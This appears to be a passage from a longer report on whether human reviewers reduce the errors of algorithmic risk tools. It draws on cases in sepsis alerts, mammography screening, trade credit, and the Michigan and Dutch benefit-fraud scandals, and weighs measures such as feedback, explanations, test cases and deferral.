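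Part of that gap had other causes. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, their hospital and changes in death rates over time, Escobar and colleagues found a 16% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Applied to the 20.4%, that is about three fewer deaths per 100 patients who reached the threshold.

This is strong evidence for a study that wasn't fully randomised. Every hospital eventually got the system, and the researchers calculated scores the same way before and after. But the order was random for only the first three hospitals. For the other 16, it depended on practical considerations, such as when installation teams were available, so some other improvement could have reached a hospital at about the same time.

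The study tested the alerts, the remote nurses and the rapid-response nurses together. The rapid-response nurses were on duty day and night at hospitals with the system, had no patients of their own, and might have saved lives without any alerts. To measure the value of the remote nurses, Kaiser would have had to send alerts straight to the wards at some hospitals and through the remote nurses at others. It had shown scores directly to ward clinicians at two pilot hospitals, but the main analysis excluded those hospitals because their procedures differed.

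### Sepsis alerts that clinicians confirm

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis tool developed at Johns Hopkins University, sends alerts to the clinicians treating the patient. They open a page in the patient's record and enter whether they think the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* covers two years of use at five hospitals. The tool screened 469,419 visits and produced 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 visits. It caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

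Adams and colleagues published the main study of patient outcomes in 2022. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's adjusted risk of death was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

Unusually, the tool had flagged the patients in both groups, which differed in how quickly somebody responded. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the human step than the Kaiser study is. But nobody randomised the response. A ward with plenty of nurses will probably confirm alerts faster and also give antibiotics, fluids and everything else faster, so its patients might have done better even without the tool. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, overstates the evidence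 by describing the study as a trial that showed reduced mortality.

The study also measured the benefit of promptly confirming a correct alert. Reviewers are supposed to reject wrong alerts too, and clinicians declined to confirm 62% of the alerts they evaluated. Those decisions may have spared many patients unnecessary antibiotics, but any mistaken ones delayed treatment for people who needed it. The mortality result doesn't show how often the clinicians were right to decline.

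Clinicians responded to far more TREWS alerts than Epic alerts. The commentary reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic sepsis model in 2023. It suggests that TREWS did better largely because nurses and intensive care doctors helped to design it, though it accepts that the two systems differ in many other ways. A simpler explanation is that people stop reading alerts that are usually wrong. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital where the developers, on clinicians' advice, made TREWS wait for a sign of organ trouble before alerting anyone. That should reduce false alarms, but it also delays the warning for some patients.

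*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts in emergency care, but only three looked beyond the accuracy of the predictions. In one of these, a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. This trial too tested the alert and the clinician's response together, because no group had the alert without a clinician to act on it. Faster antibiotics also do not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

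### Mammograms with one reader or two

In the Swedish breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to one in which software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also gave the radiologists advice on the scans they read.

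*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports results for the first 80,033 women in the trial. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Slightly more cancers were found with AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the results for all 105,915 women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, or about one extra cancer for every 700 women screened. False positives did not increase significantly, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

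The number of interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next and include those that screening missed, is a better test than the number of cancers found, because some of the cancers found would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises the latest results, in which the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. That difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to show only that AI-supported reading was no worse. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, a significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

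In the MASAI trial, most scans in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and the programme still found more cancers. This directly challenges the idea that more human review means fewer errors. But the software both decided how many people read each scan and advised those readers, so the trial can't show how much each role contributed to the gain.

Nor does it show that the remaining radiologist was unnecessary. A 44% cut in readings implies that roughly one scan in ten had a second reader, so about a tenth of women had the highest score. Fewer than 1% of women had cancer, and in the interim results radiologists called back only 2.2% of those in the AI group. They must therefore have cleared most of the scans with a score of 10. They also provided a check on the low scores. When researchers applied the same version of the software to old Norwegian scans, 87.1% of the cancers found at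 screening had a score of 10. Under the MASAI rule, the other 12.9% would have depended on a single radiologist noticing something in a scan that the software considered less risky. (A newer version gave 93.5% of these cancers a score of 10.)

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, went further towards removing the human reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and that AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that scans above the AI's threshold went to a meeting of radiologists, so "alone" is slightly misleading. The study therefore supports replacing the people who do the first reading while radiologists still decide whom to call back.

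These results look better than those of the chest X-ray experiment, in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average accuracy. The tasks differed, since a screening radiologist looks for one disease in a standard image. MASAI also used a fixed rule based on the AI's score to decide which scans needed a second opinion, so it didn't rely on radiologists to judge how far to trust the AI on every scan.

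### Letting credit staff adjust the recommendation

The most direct field test of overrides comes from trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes an experiment run with Credit2B, a company whose neural network scores business customers and recommends how much credit to give each one. The experiment covered 428 suppliers and almost 500,000 customers. At the end of November 2018, a random half of the suppliers got an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended credit line, with instructions to use it if they had private information about a customer. The other half saw the recommendation as before. Neither group knew about the experiment.

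Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations but didn't lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. The share of money that became overdue fell 13% more for suppliers with the slider than for those without it, and their customers' debts were less likely to end up with a collection agency. If the scores had contained all the useful information, shifting credit towards lower-scored customers should have led to more late payments.

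The improvement came from private companies with no accounts on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter, about which the model had little information. For listed companies, and for private ones with social media accounts, the slider made no significant difference to payments. Suppliers had also been more likely to write comments about the customers whose credit they later changed most. In one comment, a supplier noted that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough" to offer 45 days from the start.

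Where several suppliers were competing for the same customer, overriding the model with the slider made payments worse. The suppliers may have accepted this risk on purpose, since their sales orders grew much more than those of the other group. If so, not every late payment should count as an error of judgment, because the suppliers wanted to make a profit and the model was trained to predict late payment.

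This experiment tested the effect of human discretion, because both groups had the same tool and differed only in how easily they could depart from its recommendations. It did not compare discretion with none, since some suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommendations, within limits or with a senior manager's approval. The researchers followed payments for only two months, had not registered their subgroups in advance, and inferred use of the slider from the amounts lent because the system didn't record it. One of them also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), keeps the main conclusion that discretion reduced credit risk and increased orders.

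Later studies of lending suggest that the result depends on what staff know and what they want. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car loans that compared human underwriting with an algorithm. Loans underwritten by the algorithm made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex, risky ones, which raises doubts about the common advice to automate easy cases and leave hard ones to people. The gap was also wider at thresholds where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

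Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. According to their slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, loan officers made the decisions until 2020, AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then officers have made them after seeing the AI's recommendation. Their 2025 paper, *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, finds that officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put in a database, and less when their own interests diverged from the company's. These findings fit both experiments, although this study was not randomised.

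ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations.

### Fraud findings without a human

Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide whether people had committed benefit fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared people's benefit claims with their employers' reports. When the two didn't match, it issued a finding of fraud "without any human intervention", as a critic of the system told Michigan Public (2015). The agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the usual number. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

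This was a matching rule, much simpler than a model that learns from data. One basic fault was that the agency averaged employers' quarterly wage reports across the weeks of the quarter. Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for six weeks, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other seven weeks. The employer reports $7,800, which averages $600 a week over 13 weeks, so the claimant appears to have hidden $600 of income in every week of unemployment.

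According to Government Technology, MiDAS decided cases without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, including some that went back to 2007. The agency then reviewed its findings from that period. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed:

| | Decided by computer alone | Started by computer, then referred to an investigator |
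|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Upheld | 15% | 56% |

Many accounts give a higher error rate of 93%. The Associated Press (2017) traced that figure to an earlier stage of the review, when the agency had checked 22,427 of the computer-only cases. The Wisconsin Law Review mistakenly applies it to more than 60,000 findings. Across both groups in the table, the agency reversed about 70% of the findings.

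In most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The system had therefore often correctly flagged a problem with a payment but mislabeled it as fraud, and that label triggered the penalty.

### Did the investigators halve the error rate?

The error rate in the table was 44% for cases with human involvement and 85% for those without, but nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, so we can't conclude that human involvement caused the difference. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the agency says that the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. People who answer an agency's questions may differ from people who never reply, perhaps because a letter went to an old address. Staff may also have received the more suspicious cases.

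The review also included only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it left out anyone an investigator had cleared. Suppose 100 flagged people reach an investigator and 15 are guilty, the same share as was upheld in the computer-only group. If the investigator clears 73 of the 85 innocent people and none of the guilty, 15 of the remaining 27 fraud findings are correct, or 56%. But if 56 of the 100 were guilty, an investigator who cleared nobody would also be right 56% of the time. The official figure is therefore compatible with investigators removing most of the false alarms or none of them.

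The boundary between the groups is also uncertain. In May 2017 the agency reported roughly 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, but its final count had only 22,589 that went to an investigator, while the number of computer-only cases had grown to 40,195. Some cases with minor staff involvement may have been counted as computer-only. The final count also excludes 4,955 cases that people had already appealed, and those people may have had stronger arguments than those who didn't appeal.

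Human involvement left many errors in place. Even among cases that went to an investigator, the agency later reversed 44%, almost 10,000 findings. Averaged wages help to explain why. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count of 6,872 reversed findings with staff involvement, 72% of which involved averaged wages. An employee who checked such a case against the same averaged figure would have found the computer's sums correct. To catch the mistake, someone had to ask which weeks the person had actually worked.

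The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015 and now leaves them to trained staff. Some of the people it had accused waited almost nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan STPP (2024).

### Dutch officials who weren't told why

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities adopted a model that scored applications for childcare benefits by their risk of being incorrect, and they had people review flagged cases from the start. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on investigations by the Dutch parliament and data protection authority, the developers had compared past applications that officials considered correct with ones they considered incorrect. The model gave points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and changed its own rules as it learned from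 new cases. Software approved low-risk applications automatically, and civil servants reviewed those with the highest scores.

The civil servant did not learn why an application had a high score. A reviewer who knows that a score reflects an unusually large number of childcare hours can call the nursery to check. Without that reason, the reviewer has to search the whole file for faults, and most files contain a small one. Officials could label a parent a fraudster however minor the fault. A missing signature was enough for the authorities to demand back everything the family had received, often tens of thousands of euros.

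Review also came too late to prevent the first harm, because a family's payments stopped as soon as the model selected them. Some later steps had no real review. If someone with the fraud label owed more than €3,000, the authorities automatically assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence, and the family lost the right to repay in instalments.

The officials had biases of their own. After a warning about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, whom they found by searching a database without using the risk model. If wrongful findings from such investigations entered the records, the model could have learned to flag similar families.

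By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and the government had resigned over the scandal. Harsh laws and recovery policies did much of the damage, so Amnesty International doesn't attribute all of it to the model. The Dutch government denied that a yes-or-no question about citizenship amounted to using nationality as a risk factor, but Amnesty rejects this defence. A person reviewed every high-risk case, and the agency still wrongly accused thousands of people, though the case can't show whether officials made more or fewer errors than the model would have made alone.

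Amnesty found that 90% of the cases opened because of one Danish model, used to detect people who had secretly moved abroad, were not fraud (Fortune, 2024). The insurer in the earlier example had a similar share of false alarms, and in both cases the harm depends on what happens to the people flagged.

### What reviewers knew and what errors cost them

| Reviewers | Information beyond the score | Time | Feedback | Cost of a false alarm to the organisation |
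|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser nurses | The patient's chart | Screening alerts was their job | They followed the patient afterwards | A colleague's visit to the ward |
| TREWS clinicians | The patient in front of them | Fitted in around other work | Usually within days | Unneeded tests and antibiotics |
| MASAI radiologists | The scan | 44% fewer readings | Quick for women called back, slow for misses | An unnecessary recall |
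| Trade suppliers | Their own dealings with the customer | They chose which accounts to adjust | Payment or non-payment within months | A lost sale |
| Michigan investigators | Some contact with the claimant | A backlog, after staff cuts | Mainly from appeals | Little at first, since penalties brought in money |
| Dutch officials | The file, but no reason for the score | Unclear | Poor, since families couldn't learn what to contest | Little at first, since recovered money counted as success |

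Access to information only partly explains the differences between these cases. The Dutch officials clearly lacked important information, but Michigan's investigators could contact the claimant and still upheld thousands of bad findings. Information helps only if reviewers use it to question the point the tool got wrong.

Time matters partly because some reviewers can choose which cases to spend it on. The average supplier in the Credit2B experiment had more than 7,000 customers and couldn't have studied them all, but staff could accept most of the recommendations and change the few they knew something about. This kind of selective overriding reduces errors. Clinicians who receive a sepsis alert don't have this choice, because whoever is treating the patient must respond to each alert.

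Suppliers also found out fairly soon whether they had been right. An official who wrongly accuses someone of fraud may never find out, and neither may anyone who monitors the system, because an innocent person who pays without appealing looks the same in the agency's records as a guilty one.

The biggest difference is who lost money from false alarms. A supplier loses a sale if it refuses a good customer and loses the goods if it trusts a bad one, so it has reason to avoid both errors. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, according to the Wisconsin Law Review. The Dutch tax authorities had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of their detection methods. In both agencies, a reviewer who cleared an innocent person reduced the amount collected, which others might use to judge the system.

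The six settings differ in too many ways to prove that incentives caused the difference, but the lending studies support that explanation, because human decisions were worse where staff had interests of their own. This should worry banks that rely on people to review money-laundering alerts. A bank that reports a suspicious customer often never learns whether the suspicion was justified. It can also be fined heavily for failing to report, while a needless report costs it very little. In both respects, its analysts are more like the benefit officials than the suppliers with the slider.

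## Training reviewers and designing their work

Reviewers reduce errors only if they override a tool's wrong outputs far more often than its right ones. Telling them to be more sceptical probably isn't enough, because they will correct more of the tool's mistakes but also overrule more of its right outputs.

Researchers measure these two effects separately. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the share of wrong AI outputs that people follow, and underreliance as the share of right ones that they reject. If *c* is again the chance that a reviewer overrides a wrong output and *f* the chance that they override a right one, overreliance is 1 − *c* and underreliance is *f*. A fall in overreliance alone doesn't show that total errors fell, because underreliance may have risen. Suppose a tool is right 98% of the time, and a training course raises *c* from 50% to 70% but also raises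 *f* from 1% to 3%. In 1,000 cases, reviewers now correct 14 errors instead of 10, but they add about 29 instead of 10, so the number of errors left after review rises from about 20 to 35.

Organisations can try many measures, and most have had little testing on real decisions:

| Measure | Main cost | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on outcomes | Long waits, and investigations done only to learn the answer | Mostly laboratories |
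| Teaching the tool's weaknesses | New lessons after each update | Laboratories |
| Explanations of the score | Reading time and false reassurance | Laboratories and online surveys |
| Own judgment before the score | Almost as much time as deciding without the tool | Laboratories, plus a related field experiment in lending |
| Inserted test cases | Time spent on cases that aren't real | Little evidence with risk tools |
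| Caseload limits | More staff or fewer reviews | Only indirect field evidence |
| Sending only some cases to people | Nobody checks the rest | A large trial in breast screening |
| Choosing reviewers by results | Many audited overrides | Court records, but no trial |
| Practice without the tool | Worse decisions during practice | Proposed but largely untested |
| Layered oversight | Staff for each layer | Case studies on paper |

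### Telling reviewers how cases turned out

In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI usually did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this is partly because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-analysed all 74 studies and found that the typical one had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 studies gave any participants such feedback.

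The table compares people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone, in standard deviations with 95% intervals. Negative numbers mean the combination did worse.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results where the AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Explanations were associated with clearly worse results when people got no feedback, and possibly better results when they did. This makes sense because a person who sees both the explanation and the right answer can learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

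These results are correlational. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so studies with feedback may have had better results for another reason, such as easier tasks. Berger and colleagues adjusted for a dozen other study characteristics, one at a time, and the pattern remained, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. Also, only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback.

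Green and Chen varied feedback in their earlier experiment on bail and loans, and instant feedback lowered participants' scores. One likely reason is that single outcomes are noisy. If a defendant with a 20% risk is rearrested, a good forecast looks bad, and a participant who adjusts in response will make the next forecast worse.

Real reviewers often have even less to learn from, because outcomes arrive late and reviewers' own decisions affect which ones they see (the "selective labels" problem). A judge gets no feedback on the people they jailed, and may not hear about a rearrest that another judge handles. A loan officer gets none on refused applicants, and may wait a year or more to learn whether the others repay. A child-protection agency may not hear about harm to a child whose family it didn't investigate. If it did investigate, it may have prevented the harm that the tool predicted.

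Even complete feedback can take a long time to be useful. Suppose a tool gives 50 applicants a 20% risk of default, and an underwriter approves them all, believing their real risk is 10%. If the underwriter is right, about five will default, but there is a 5% chance of five or fewer defaults even if the tool is right. The underwriter, who hears about the defaults one at a time over a year or more, is unlikely to notice which estimate was right. A lender would do better to report the results of all 50 overrides together, next to the 10 defaults the tool predicted.

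Practising on closed cases is quicker because the organisation already knows the outcomes. But selective labels affect practice cases too. If a lender's closed files include only approved applicants, an officer can't learn from them which refusals were mistakes.

### Teaching the tool's weaknesses

General education about AI doesn't seem to fully protect people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some received a language model's normal suggestions on six written cases, and others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of them. The physicians who saw the planted errors reasoned less accurately. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it reduced the effect of the errors.

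Teaching reviewers where a particular tool fails is more promising. Suppose an insurer's tool is correct on 90% of all claims but only 60% of motorcycle claims, which make up a tenth of the total. It is then correct on about 93% of the other claims. By the override condition, investigators reduce errors on motorcycle claims if they are more than 1.5 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. On other claims, they must be more than 14 times as likely. Investigators with a ratio of 5 would therefore reduce errors on motorcycle claims but add errors on the others, so the insurer should tell them to concentrate on motorcycle claims.

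Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved people's performance in a dynamic control task. The result is encouraging, but controlling a simulated process is quite different from judging a claim. The insurer also needs to find the weaknesses first by monitoring each type of claim separately, and it has to repeat the training after each update.

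### Explaining the score

In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is unsound. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a reasonably accurate model, and others came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

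About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. For the biased models, it highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, which is a sign of age. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. With AI, their accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
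|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations restored at most a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased models. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the faults in the heatmaps obvious and was surprised that clinicians kept relying on the predictions. But to use such a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that it highlights bone, realise that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the prediction is worthless. The experiment was an online survey, and doctors might have been more careful with a patient in front of them.

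Other studies also found little benefit. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The heatmap's contribution was not statistically significant. *From Text to Trust* tested whether analysis written by a language model helped people predict incomes and reoffending, and found no significant change in accuracy, overreliance or underreliance.

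*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* offers a reason for the mixed record. It argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and found situations where explanations did reduce overreliance. If so, explanations should help most when checking them is much easier than working out the answer. A reviewer can check "Two missed payments, page 14" in a few seconds, but checking a list of 30 factors and their weights could take longer than reading the file.

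### Recording a judgment before seeing the score

An organisation can also hide the score until the reviewer has entered an estimate. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think about a case before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than showing explanations did. It helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, and people tended to perform better with the designs they liked less.

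These results mostly concern *c*, so they don't show whether total errors fall. Green and Chen's larger experiment measured overall accuracy, which was highest when people were asked for their own estimate first. In Tian Lu's field experiment, loan officers also made more accurate decisions when encouraged to question the AI.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that asking people to consider their own confidence didn't substantially improve their ability to tell good advice from bad. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments in which partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest, reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. But the tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar, where people can check an answer on the spot, as they can't with a forecast of rearrest.

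Recording estimates first has another advantage, which is that a formula can combine two independent opinions. Analysts can fit it to past cases:

ln(final odds) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × ln(tool's odds) + *b*₂ × ln(reviewer's odds)

If reviewers add nothing to the score, *b*₂ will be close to zero. Berger and colleagues consider the gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgments to be well documented, and the chest X-ray experiment also pointed to such a gain. The drawback is that the reviewer no longer has the last word, although an organisation could show the reviewer the combined estimate as advice.

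Reviewers who form an opinion before seeing the tool's score take almost as long as they would without the tool. An organisation that doesn't have time for this in every case could hide the score in a random tenth of cases and still measure how well reviewers judge unaided.

### Inserting known test cases

In airport security, software sometimes adds the image of a fake weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. An organisation could do the same with a risk tool by mixing old cases that the tool got wrong into the reviewers' queue.

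*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. In the earlier example of a tool that was wrong in one case out of 1,000, a careful reviewer found an error about once a month. Adding 20 wrong outputs to every 1,000 real cases raises that to about once a day, and the reviewer finds out straight away whether they caught each added error.

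Test cases also measure *c* directly. If a reviewer catches 25 of 50 errors, the estimate is 50%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The organisation also needs to include cases the tool got right, to measure *f*. If every test case is an error, reviewers can get a perfect score by overriding everything, and they may carry that habit into real cases.

Test cases can't cover errors that nobody knows about. An insurer that never investigates unflagged claims has few examples of missed fraud to put in the queue. Staff also have to remove each test case before anyone acts on it. This is easy with an insurance claim but risky with a child-abuse report, because a test report left in the system could send an investigator to a family's door. The argument for using test cases with risk tools rests mainly on experience in other fields, so an organisation should try them with some of its reviewers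 first and compare those reviewers' errors on real cases with everyone else's.

### Limiting caseloads

The insurer's tool flags 1,140 claims a quarter. If a proper check takes two hours, the insurer needs about five full-time investigators. If it has only two, they can spend 50 minutes on each claim or check about 475 properly. An insurer that limits caseloads must also decide what happens to the other 665 claims. It could raise the threshold and pay them, which would let more fraud through, or delay them, which would harm honest claimants.

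Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for quickly accepting AI outputs. Growing workloads may partly explain why the radiologists who used an AI to find blood clots rejected fewer of its findings over time. An insurer could measure the effect of workload by giving randomly chosen investigators half the usual number of files, then auditing a sample of everyone's decisions.

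### Sending only some cases to people

In an approach called deferral, people review only the cases where the tool's prediction is uncertain and leave the rest to the software. To decide which cases to defer, an organisation can compare the expected cost of human review with that of relying on the software.

Let *p* be the risk according to a well-calibrated tool. Count a false alarm as a cost of 1, a miss as *m*, and the reviewer's time as *k*. Suppose the reviewer wrongly clears a share *u* of bad cases and wrongly flags a share *v* of good ones. The tool alone should choose the cheaper of clearing the case, which costs *mp* on average, and flagging it, which costs 1 − *p*. A person should therefore decide the case if

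*ump* + *v*(1 − *p*) + *k* < the smaller of *mp* and 1 − *p*

Suppose a lender considers a default nine times as bad as refusing a good borrower, so *m* = 9, and each review costs 0.05 times as much as refusing a good borrower. If its underwriters get 20% of both good and bad cases wrong, it should send them applications with a default risk between about 3% and 29%. If they get 40% wrong, the range shrinks to between about 8% and 13%. If they get half wrong, the lender shouldn't send them any applications, because they are no more accurate than guessing.

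The rule treats the reviewer as equally reliable at every level of risk, which is often false. Cases that are hard for the tool may be even harder for people, as complex loans were for the underwriters in the car-loan experiment. A lender should measure *u* and *v* separately for low, medium and high scores by sending underwriters a random sample of cases from each group.

Average accuracy is not enough to make this decision. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, an AI that looked for a severe lung condition on chest X-rays was right 84.7% of the time, and physicians 80.8%. We can't tell from these averages whether the physicians were better than the AI on the X-rays where it was uncertain.

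Deferral also doesn't catch mistakes the tool makes with high confidence. An applicant with forged payslips may get a risk score of 1%, and then no underwriter will look at the file unless the lender also checks some low-risk applications at random. Still, dividing work by score has better field evidence than most of the other measures, because the Swedish breast screening trial used a score to decide how many radiologists read each scan. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial didn't test leaving cases entirely to software.

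### Choosing reviewers by their results

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Override rates don't measure this ability, so the organisation has to audit a random sample of overrides.

Suppose 30 of an investigator's 50 audited overrides were right. That 60% is above the 50% needed to reduce errors, but the margin of error is about 14 points, so the investigator could easily be adding errors. A four-in-five chance of telling a true rate of 60% from 50% would require about 200 audited overrides. Few reviewers make that many in a year, and a manager who picks the top scorers after 20 overrides will mostly reward luck.

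Reviewers' confidence can't replace an audit, because more confident people did worse in Green and Chen's first experiment. Experience is a better guide, but not a reliable one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong, while very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. These figures probably exaggerate the effect in practice, because the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

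Auditing only overrides also gives reviewers an incentive to override the tool only when it is blatantly wrong. A reviewer who makes two such overrides a year will have a perfect record while letting many errors through. The audit should therefore include cases in which the reviewer accepted the tool's output.

Judges differ persistently in how well they override, so selecting reviewers by skill could work in principle. But even hundreds of cases per judge gave imprecise estimates of that skill. Most organisations will probably benefit more from using audits to find the types of case where overrides usually fail than to rank reviewers.

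### Does using AI erode unaided skill?

Reviewers need some skill of their own to recognise a tool's mistakes and take over when it breaks down. If using the tool weakens that skill, review will become less effective.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

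Critics have offered several other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. The patients examined without AI may have been different from earlier ones. One doctor told The Hospitalist that his own detection rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset, though this objection applies more to one doctor's rate than to the combined figures. Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as a source of hypotheses to test.

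In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
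| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. The loss of skill might therefore be real but temporary.

The Norwegian results can't rule out a lasting loss, however. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the study, which could hide a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. It is also unclear how far these findings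 apply to underwriters or judges, who don't search a moving image for a visible object.

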